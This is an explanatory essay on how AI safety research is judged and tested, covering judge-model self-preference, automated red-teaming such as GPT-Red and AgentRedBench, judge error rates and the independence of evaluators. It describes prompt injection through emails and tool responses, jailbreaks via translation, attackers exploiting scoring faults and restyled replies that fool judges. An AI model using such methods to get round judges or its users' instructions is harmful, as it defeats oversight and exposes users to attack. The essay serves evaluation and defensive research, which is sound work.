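
The words "equally good" make self-preference difficult to measure. If a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and another model's answers 6, its own may simply be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two by bringing in human scores. In simplified form, their equation for a judge's score is

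judge's score = *c* + *β* × human score + *γ* × own + *λ* × family + error

*c* accounts for how generous the judge is, and *β* for how closely its scores follow the human ones. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so *γ* is the extra credit the judge gives its own text at a given human score. Similarly, *λ* is the extra credit it gives text from related models, such as others by the same company.

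Suppose *c* is 0, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25, with scores running from 0 to 1. If people give two texts 0.5 each, the judge will give its own text 0.65 and the other 0.40. But if people give the judge's text 0.4 and the other text 0.7, the judge will give its own text 0.57 and the other 0.56. The judge will then look fair, because its bias makes up for the weakness of its own text.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this method to nine models' answers to almost 600 questions and summarising tasks, with three human ratings per answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, while the small model Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The method assumes that the human scores measure quality well. If a model's answers are better in some way that the raters missed, the difference will show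 up in *γ* as bias.

Judging research papers is closer to the laboratory's problem of picking good proposals than judging short answers is. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with 100 human papers from ICLR and 100 model-written papers on the same topics. The writing agent invented its experimental results because running the experiments would have taken too long. A model reviewer still gave the model-written paper the higher score in 66 per cent of pairs and the human paper the higher score in 26 per cent.

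Li and colleagues then showed 15 of these pairs to people, who preferred the human paper in 56.7 per cent of their judgements and the model-written one in 33.3 per cent, reversing the earlier result. The researchers had chosen the pairs with the largest differences in the model reviewer's scores, where its mistakes are likely to be biggest, so the reversal may not hold for all 100 pairs. Writing style seems to be part of the explanation. When a model rephrased 40 per cent of a set of human papers without changing their content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the acceptance threshold of 6.

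They also found that human papers whose abstracts contained more negative words, such as those about bias, risk and attacks, tended to receive lower scores. Safety research can hardly avoid these words. The finding is only a correlation. Model-written papers showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they discussed the same subjects in a cheerful tone. A laboratory could test its own judge by submitting two versions of a proposal with identical experiments, one framed as "find out where the assistant deceives users" and the other as "improve the assistant's honesty".

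LLM-REVal's main simulation used DeepSeek models for both writing and reviewing, so self-preference could have explained the result. But Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers. Those models had not written the papers, so their bias must be toward something in model-written text in general.

A reanalysis of a different experiment supports this reading. Laurito and colleagues, in *AI–AI Bias* (2025), had five models write descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and a human one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, arranged the results in grids with a row for each writer and a column for each judge, and fitted the equation

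*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

In this equation, *y*ᵢⱼ is how often judge *j* chose writer *i*'s text over the human text. The term *a*ᵢ is how attractive writer *i*'s text is to every judge, and *b*ⱼ is how much judge *j* likes model-written text from any source. The own-model premium, *γ*, applies only when a model judges its own text, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains.

On research abstracts, models chose their own text 60.5 per cent of the time and other models' text 61.5 per cent. Over all three subjects, they chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6), so Żatuchin found no detectable own-model premium. To check this, he shuffled the labels matching judges to writers. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 17 gave a premium at least as large as the real one. The judges' shared taste was much stronger. The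 five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time.

Żatuchin calculates that the experiment would almost certainly have detected a premium of five points but could easily have missed one of two or three. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. He declares that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question bears on his business. His analysis doesn't rule out self-preference in other settings. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found it on their tasks in GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of his five models, and in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he didn't include. Żatuchin cites a study of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down.

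A laboratory could remove self-preference by replacing the judge with another company's model, but the shared taste would remain. If one model wrote all two hundred proposals, this taste would do little harm, because every proposal would get roughly the same bonus and the ranking would stay the same. It would matter if the laboratory added ten proposals from people to improve its coverage, because the judge may reject them for their style.

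Having one model rewrite all the proposals in the same style before judging should help. Żatuchin cites a study in which this cut self-preference by a third to a half. The remaining preference may come from content familiar to the judge, which rewriting can't remove without changing the idea. The laboratory could instead rank the human proposals separately and reserve a few of the ten places for them.

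### Scores before and after the experiment

Most of these studies treat expert opinion as the right answer. Si, Hashimoto and Yang had found that reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than human ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they tested whether such ratings hold up once the ideas are carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned them ideas, some from experts and some from a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

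The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas moved ahead on several measures. With only 43 projects the final order is uncertain, but the larger fall in the model's scores is a reason for caution about judging ideas on paper. The first reviewers, who were also experts, had apparently given the model credit for qualities that did not hold up when the projects were carried out. A judge model that predicted their opinions perfectly would have made the same mistake. The blinded reviewers in *IdeaTaste* may have been warier, since they marked models' proposals down most on expected success and least on presentation.

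If opinions are a poor guide, a laboratory could train a model to predict results directly. Wen, Si and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They collected pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, along with benchmark results showing which worked better. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On pairs about language processing, the system picked the better method 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 48.9 per cent for human experts.

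This result is compatible with TASTE, in which the models did worse than the experts, because the two studies measured different things. The right answer in TASTE is what a researcher preferred, and nobody ran the proposals, whereas in the prediction study it is the method that scored higher in an experiment. Researchers may agree fairly well about which proposal is more worthwhile and still be unable to guess which of two plausible methods will win on a benchmark. They scored 48.9 per cent in the prediction study, which is no better than chance, so the system beat a weak standard.

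Training explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Wen and colleagues also tried leading models without special training, including OpenAI's o3, and these did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. Almost all the models in TASTE performed at a similar level, and none had been trained on the outcomes of earlier proposals. The two studies agree that general-purpose models are poor judges of untested research, but a model trained on thousands of results can become a useful judge. Wen and colleagues' trained system was right 63.6 per cent of the time on new, unpublished ideas.

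A laboratory could build such a predictor for the parts of safety research that produce a score. The training methods and benchmark scores from Anthropic's August study would be natural data to start with. The predictor could then choose which of two hundred fixes for sycophancy to test first, and the experiments would correct some of its errors. For fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which threat to study next, nobody has a comparable record of thousands of past choices with agreed outcomes.

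Even where the record exists, the predictor learns only what the benchmark measured. Perfect forecasts of every score in the August study would have given the laboratory no reason to choose the method for power-seeking that proved much safer in the audit.

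## How far can model-written attacks be trusted?

A laboratory can usually try an attack and find out within minutes whether it works, whereas it has to guess from how proposals read when it shortlists them. Suppose that in one of the thousand attacks in the sycophancy project, a user claiming to be a doctor insists on a wrong dose and the assistant gives in. This counterexample shows that the assistant has a weakness, whether a model or a researcher wrote the attack.

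If none of the thousand attacks works, the proposer's biases can undermine any conclusion about other attacks. The result is evidence about those only if the thousand were a fair sample.

### Confirming that an attack worked

An attack should count only if it uses powers a real attacker would have, causes real harm, and works again when repeated.

Limiting what the attacker can do matters most for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests prompt injection on agents that work with business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. Its attacking model may write wherever an outsider could, for instance in an incoming email or a support ticket, but may not change the user's request, the agent's code or the tools. An attacker that could rewrite the request would always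 succeed, so we would learn nothing about the agent from its success.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) set similar limits for OpenAI's attacking agent of the same name. The agent may edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and it earns no reward in training for an invalid attack. They also reject jailbreaks that already contain the harmful material and only ask the model to translate it, because the reply would give the attacker nothing new.

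Wallace and colleagues needed such checks because a model trained to succeed will learn to exploit faults in the scoring. In one of their examples, the target has instructions to avoid special symbols, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program mistakes the Chinese characters for forbidden symbols, so the attack exposes a fault in the program rather than in the target. They describe exploiting ambiguous cases like this as a common trick of their attacking models.

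A target can break a rule without clearly causing harm. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), an automated red-teaming system, includes a request for a summary in exactly three sentences that also gives a detailed explanation. The target wrote several paragraphs, and the system recorded a failure. A person given the same request might well have written several paragraphs too, and a developer might not want to change this behavior.

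Repeating an attack matters because a model's replies vary by chance. An attack that works once in 10,000 tries is still a counterexample, but a single recorded success in that many tries may be the judge's mistake.

### How judge models err

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with people on replies to five methods of attack on four openly available models. A judge model flagged replies as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, they confirmed only 1,437 as harmful, or about 22 per cent, although the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. Four other judges, tested on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, did only slightly better than chance on average.

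All these replies had already fooled or convinced one judge, so they included no obvious refusals and were harder to judge than an ordinary set. But these are the kind of replies that a laboratory reports as successful attacks.

Some attacks succeed mainly because the judge has many chances to make a mistake. One method in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. After 1,000 harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 10,000, a false success is nearly certain. Another method uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search, so it can move towards harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags.

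If people check a sample, the laboratory can correct the overall rate:

true success rate = judged success rate × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports two audits of a judge with high recall but low precision. On the same collection of human-written jailbreaks, its precision was about 0.60 in the first audit and 0.48 in the second. With a precision of 0.48 and a recall close to 1, a judged success rate of 40 per cent means a true success rate of about 19 per cent. The laboratory should estimate precision separately for each method of attack, since some methods exploit the judge more than others.

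Judges also miss successful attacks. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of the replies could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered harmful replies to deceive the judges, some judges rated every one as safe.

A missed success is harder to find than a false one because people can often read every flagged reply, but there may be many thousands of unflagged ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for flagged replies for this reason, so the labels can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed. A laboratory can roughly estimate that number by having people read a random sample of the apparent failures, though a small sample will seldom catch a rare kind of mistake.

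### What a second judge adds

In AgentRedBench, the judge labels each attempt a success, a partial success or a failure. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the attacker, target and judge. Dingeto and Leeney had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 re-judge 178 attempts from that run.

| | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: partial | GPT-5.4: failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: success | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Haiku: partial | 2 | 24 | 1 |
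| Haiku: failure | 0 | 11 | 75 |

The two judges gave the same verdict on 159 attempts, or 89.3 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur even if each had handed out its verdicts at random, and Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Here *P*ₑ is (65 × 62 + 27 × 38 + 86 × 78) / 178², or 0.371, so kappa is (0.893 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) = 0.830. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

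This value is high, but the remaining disagreements are mostly in one direction. GPT-5.4 found at least partial harm in 11 attempts that Haiku had rated as failures, while Haiku found harm in only three that GPT-5.4 had rated as failures. Dingeto and Leeney take this as evidence against self-preference, because Haiku wrote the attacks and might be expected to overrate their success. But Haiku was also the target, and missing harm made it look safer, so the two effects could have offset each other.

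The 11 attempts are 13 per cent of those that Haiku had called failures. A laboratory with only the first judge would have recorded them as failed attacks. The second judge was therefore most useful for finding overlooked weaknesses. A high kappa also doesn't show that the judges were right, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

AdversaBench uses a larger panel, in which three judge models vote on whether the target failed and a fourth settles any split. Khandelwal started from 45 prompts, had models rewrite each one up to five times to make it harder, and deliberately chose a weak target. Every prompt eventually produced a confirmed failure. The judges agreed 80 to 87 per cent of the time, but kappa was between −0.05 and −0.11, meaning they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

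These figures fit the 30 prompts of Khandelwal's pilot better than the full 45. With 30 prompts, one judge passed one reply and each of the others passed three. For the first judge and either of the others, chance agreement is (29/30 × 27/30) + (1/30 × 3/30), or 87.3 per cent, and observed agreement was 26 out of 30, or 86.7 per cent. The two judges must therefore never have passed the same reply, and they agreed often only because both usually voted "failure".

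Kappa tends to fall when nearly every case has the same label, so these values don't prove that the judges were guessing. Khandelwal recommends reporting where the judges disagree. Five of the seven disagreements were on instruction-following prompts and none were on reasoning prompts, so a laboratory would know which successes a person should read.

The panel was not very independent of the attackers. The model that wrote most of the attacks was also one of the three judges, and it passed only one reply. The model that wrote stronger attacks when the first ones failed also decided the cases where the judges disagreed. A second opinion on an attack is worth more if it comes from a model that didn't help write it.

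Sometimes the laboratory doesn't have to rely on a judge's opinion. Each AgentRedBench scenario has a specific sign of success, such as an email sent to the attacker's address, and many of OpenAI's tasks use a program to check whether the target broke a rule. Some failures, such as an assistant overpraising a poem, have no such sign.

### What follows when no attack works

The coverage formula also gives a bound here, if *p* now stands for the share of a proposer's attacks that would succeed. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures:

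*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 attacks with no success, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Dingeto and Leeney apply the same calculation, known as the rule of three, to a program that screens what agents read. The program raised no false alarms on 110 harmless texts, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.7 per cent.

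But the bound applies only to attacks that this proposer would write, and it assumes that the attacks are independent and that the judge misses nothing. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when one condition changes at a time.

| Condition | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent attacks and a perfect judge | 0.3% |
| The judge misses half of the successes | 0.6% |
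| The attacks are variants of 20 ideas, and all variants of an idea succeed or fail together | 14% |
| One in ten of the attacks that users write is of a kind the proposer never writes | 10.3% of users' attacks |

In the third case, the laboratory has really tested 20 ideas, so *n* is 20. In the last case, the test covers only 90 per cent of users' attacks. The other 10 per cent might all succeed, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 10 = 10.3 per cent. Another million attacks from the same proposer would only lower this to about 10 per cent.

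In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave the model Llama 3.1 8B 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English collection. None drew an unsafe reply, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 4 per cent on the rate. Gaikwad then machine-translated the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and 35 of the 375 translated requests (9.3 per cent) drew unsafe replies. The English result was valid for English requests but did not reliably predict the rate for translated ones.

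A small judge model labelled all the replies, and no native speakers checked them, so some of the 35 may be the judge's errors. Gaikwad, an independent researcher, calls the experiment an existence proof and warns against relying on any single percentage. He expects machine translation to understate the problem, because it loses slang, local euphemisms and political references.

A success rate of zero can also result from a mistake in the test. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at NVIDIA to attack other models for any stated purpose. For some purposes that were new to it, every attack failed. The researchers found that another model had garbled the descriptions of these purposes while preparing the prompts, so the attacks pursued different goals from the ones the detector checked for. These failures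 therefore did not show that the targets could resist the intended attacks.

Even a valid bound gives limited assurance against a determined attacker. It applies to attacks sampled at random from those the proposer tends to write, but an attacker can study the assistant's replies and keep adjusting.

### How OpenAI trains GPT-Red

OpenAI tries to get wider coverage through self-play, which trains an attacker, GPT-Red, against defending models that keep improving. In each round, the training program picks a task for the defender, a place where the attacker may insert something, and a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the attack. When it submits a final version, the program checks that the attack is valid and runs the defender on it. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender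 earns one for resisting and still finishing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. The program then updates both models.

When an attack keeps working, the defender learns to resist it. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip each time this happened and recover when the attacker found a new approach. The attacker made simple attempts to override the target's instructions early on, and later wrote text that imitated the target's own reasoning.

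When Wallace and colleagues first trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They therefore trained it against many defenders, each robust to different things. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against others, so the attacker had adapted to individual targets. This is reasonable evidence that its methods varied. Their evidence that attacks on the same task varied comes mainly from reading the attacks.

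Training does not always have this effect. Padmakumar and colleagues found that their model's successful attacks were slightly less diverse on average after training than before. Training raised the model's success rate from 34 to 85 per cent on familiar purposes, but only from 21 to 29 per cent on new ones. The two sets of figures come from different kinds of judge, so the gap between 85 and 29 isn't an exact measure of how much worse the model did on new purposes. Still, training helped mostly with the purposes the developers had included.

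GPT-Red started from a much stronger model, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning of a recent flagship model. To compare it with people, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition, removed the human attacks, had models write new ones, and tested the new attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target, and better when it could practise, but GPT-Red did best.

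The competition supplied the tasks and goals, so this comparison measures how well attackers solve a given problem, not whether they would have thought of it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people might find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and used GPT-Red again to test it. In the competition scenarios, less than 4 per cent of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. But the kinds of attack that GPT-Red fails to produce could be missing from both the training and the test. The sycophancy project had the same risk, because one model wrote both the fixes and the attacks.

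To counter this problem, OpenAI kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks out of training, along with whole sets of tasks and the entire field of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 per cent of the attacks in these held-out tests. This is less reassuring than the 4 per cent, but GPT-Red wrote these attacks too, so they test new situations more than new methods of attack.

The recorded human attacks from the competition are a better check for that purpose. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after a person corrected the grade on one reply. But the competitors wrote these attacks for earlier models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. A new group of people attacking GPT-5.6 directly would provide stronger evidence.

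OpenAI also says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. Many sycophancy attacks are multi-turn because the user has to keep insisting.

### Are human attackers still needed?

Automated attackers often do better than people on the same problems. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. Only 5.2 per cent of the users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled than the rest, which would explain part of the gap. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual attacks were often about five times faster than successful automated ones.

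Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave their automated red-teaming program and human experts the same number of queries to the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The program found 47 weaknesses and the experts found 12. The program had to vary its attacks and cover six categories of misbehaviour, including data theft and the misuse of tools. It covered all six, but the researchers had chosen them beforehand, so this shows only that no category on their list was empty.

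*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why human and automated attacks are difficult to compare. Open competitions attract many beginners, who pull down the human average, but developers have more reason to worry about the best attackers. A program may also make thousands of attempts for each one a person makes, so it can find more weaknesses per hour even if each attempt is less likely to succeed.

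Gaikwad raises a more basic objection. A benchmark fixes a list of harms in advance, so a program that searches the list more thoroughly still cannot find harms missing from it. He compares this with the history of cryptography, where academics judged systems mainly by their mathematics for about two decades. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and the exploitation of human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later worked out how to recover secret keys by measuring a device's timing or power use, methods that better mathematical attacks had not led anyone to find.

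Gaikwad accepts that the list would matter less than he thinks if an automated attacker restricted to an English list found harms specific to other places as often as people from those places do. Nobody has yet reported such a test of a system like GPT-Red, which can invent methods but receives its goals from others. Gaikwad's own experiment used fixed requests and no adaptive attacker, so it shows that a list can have gaps but not that a good attacker would fail to find them.

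The two sides are mostly discussing different tasks. A laboratory that knows it wants to prevent data theft should probably let a program do most of the searching for attacks. To find out what other harms it should test for, it can ask users in other countries, doctors, teachers or the people who handle complaints, and then give their suggestions to the program.

### Estimating the weaknesses that nobody found

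If two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings can indicate how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that a model finds 40 weaknesses in an assistant, a group of researchers finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The model found 20 of the researchers' 30, or two-thirds. If that is also its success rate on weaknesses in general, its 40 are two-thirds of the total, so there are 60:

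*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of weaknesses each team found, and *m* is the number both teams found. Together the two lists contain 50 different weaknesses, which leaves about ten to find.

The calculation assumes that the weaknesses one team finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Suppose the researchers had read the same papers on jailbreaks that the model learned from, and this raised the overlap to 28. The estimate would fall to (40 × 30) / 28, or about 43. The two lists would contain 42 different weaknesses, so the search would look almost finished. But the true total could still be 60, which would leave 18 weaknesses unfound when the estimate implies only about one.

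Estimating the total number of weaknesses from the overlap between two teams' findings can give too low a figure even if the teams have nothing in common, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others. In a hypothetical system with 60 weaknesses, 30 are easy to find and 30 are hard. Each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy one and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 30, and about 25 of these are found by both. The estimated total is then about 37 instead of 60, which leaves out most of the hard ones.

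Different models can miss the same security flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on finding known flaws in real programs. There were 21 flaws that every model found and 11 that none did. Nine of those 11 were in C programs, and large C programs seem to be hard for all the models. Comparing any two models' lists of findings would have given no hint of the 11 missed flaws.

A laboratory with only one source can use how often each weakness turns up. If many weaknesses have appeared just once, others have probably not appeared at all. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains this with Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them used once and 4,343 used twice. How many more words did he know? A formula due to the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for the number unseen:

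*f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1))

where *f*₁ is the number of items seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. For Shakespeare it gives about 23,800 more words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the same formula to language models, notes that it tends to err low.

Suppose the thousand attacks reveal 50 weaknesses, 20 of them once and 10 twice. The formula estimates that there are at least 17 more. If the proposer repeats itself so much that only two weaknesses appear once, the estimate falls to almost zero, which may only mean that the proposer has stopped producing new kinds of attack. The formula estimates what the same proposer would find if it continued, and that may be much less than what exists.

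The laboratory should therefore treat all these estimates as minimums, especially when both sources are models with similar training. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files containing a known number of security flaws. When a file had nine flaws, the models typically reported only three or four. If two models both reported the same four, capture-recapture would estimate a total of (4 × 4) / 4 = 4 flaws, missing the other five.

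## What makes a selector independent?

A second judge, reviewer, or source of attacks helps only where the first one fails, so its value depends on how many mistakes the two share. A different name or developer is at best weak evidence that they share few.

Suppose two judge models each overlook 10 per cent of the sycophantic replies they read. If their errors are independent, both overlook the same reply 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the time. If they err on exactly the same replies, the figure is 10 per cent. The correlation of their errors, *r*, measures where a pair falls between these extremes. When both judges have the same error rate *p*,

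P(both err) = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

With *r* at 0.5, both judges miss 5.5 per cent of the sycophantic replies, more than five times as many as independent judges would. A laboratory can't work out *r* from how often the judges agree, because two accurate judges often agree by both being right. It needs cases with known answers to compare the judges' mistakes.

### What a proposer and a selector can share

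Shared errors have several sources, and a laboratory can remove one while leaving the others in place. The examples come from the sycophancy project.

| What they share | How it could go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data | The judge model learned from the same raters as the proposer and likes the same soothing replies | A judge trained on other data, or a person |
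| Method | Every test scores the text of the assistant's reply | Asking users a day later what they believe |
| Information | The reviewer reads only the proposer's report, which omits the failed runs | Access to every stored run and reply |
| Influence | The proposer trains against the judge's scores and learns what the judge overlooks | A judge whose verdicts the proposer never receives |
| Employer and incentives | Everyone who checks the result wants to release the assistant on time | A reviewer who gains nothing from the release |

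Replacing the judge with another company's model addresses part of the first row and none of the others. The new judge would probably still favor model-written text, as models generally do.

A selector can also lose its independence through use, because training a proposer on the selector's verdicts leaves the proposer with the errors that the selector misses. Bowkis and colleagues likewise expect that if a laboratory trains agents to win people's approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that people are least likely to notice.

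IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems, software and hardware, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means that the people checking a system did not develop it, and that they form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own tools, and if they have to share one with the developers, they should test it for errors that could hide errors in the product. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the budget for checking, so they can't stop an investigation by cutting its funds.

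Managerial and financial independence protect checkers from pressure, but honest checkers can still make the same mistakes as the developers. The rule about shared tools applies to judge models, so a laboratory that uses one judge for both training and testing should first try it on replies with known faults.

### Programs that failed together

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the computer acts on the majority's output. If the programs fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

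*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random ones. The programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

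The researchers Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in theory why separation isn't enough. Let *θ* be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. Two programmers who never communicate will both fail on it with probability *θ*². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose independently written programs fail on 1 per cent of inputs on average. If every input is equally hard, two programs fail together on 0.01 per cent of them. But if a tenth of the inputs cause all the failures, and 10 per cent of programs fail on each of those, two programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1 per cent, of all inputs, which is ten times as often.

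Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They obtained 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, written in three programming languages by agents built on models from several companies. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million random cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Many of the faulty programs contained the same error. Under the specification, they were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain radius, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points. These programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The error appeared in all three languages and with several agents.

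Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and majority votes among three failed 131 times. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 failed about 173 times on average. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make.

The launch program is only one task, but a larger study reached a similar result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 per cent, which is 44 per cent of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved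 less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

In a safety project, the scoring instructions serve as the specification. If the laboratory tells ten judges that sycophancy means backing down on a fact, all ten may pass an assistant that overpraises poems. This could happen even if each judge came from a different company, because they would all be using the same definition.

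### Agreement between different methods

Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper on psychological tests distinguishes reliability from validity in a way that applies here. It defines reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring the same trait, which may come from something in the method. Validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible, since such methods have little in common except the trait they measure.

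They also asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Suppose a laboratory scores 50 versions of its assistant for sycophancy and vagueness, once with a judge model and once by interviewing users. Suppose also that the judge's sycophancy scores correlate at 0.35 with the sycophancy scores from the interviews, but at 0.70 with the judge's own vagueness scores. The judge is probably measuring some general impression of the replies, and a second judge model with the same impression would appear to confirm its scores. The laboratory would not discover this if it measured only sycophancy or used only judge models.

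The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended the idea from measurements to scientific results in general. He called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, and warned that a result can appear robust when the methods are not independent. In one of his examples, a series of mathematical models had suggested that natural selection between groups of organisms was too weak to matter much. The biologist Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their agreement was due more to these assumptions than to how evolution works.

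Those assumptions were hard to notice because every model shared them, so comparing the models could not expose them. A laboratory has the same difficulty if all its evidence about sycophancy comes from short conversations in English. It can look for such assumptions by listing what its tests have in common and changing one item at a time.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Statisticians have a way to express shared errors as a loss of judges. Suppose the errors of *n* judges each have variance *σ*², and every pair of judges has an error correlation of *r*. The average of their errors then has variance

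*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average error of *m* independent judges would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten judges with *r* = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding judges soon stops helping because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, so even a thousand judges with *r* = 0.5 count as slightly less than two.

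*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, using 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 0.02 per cent.

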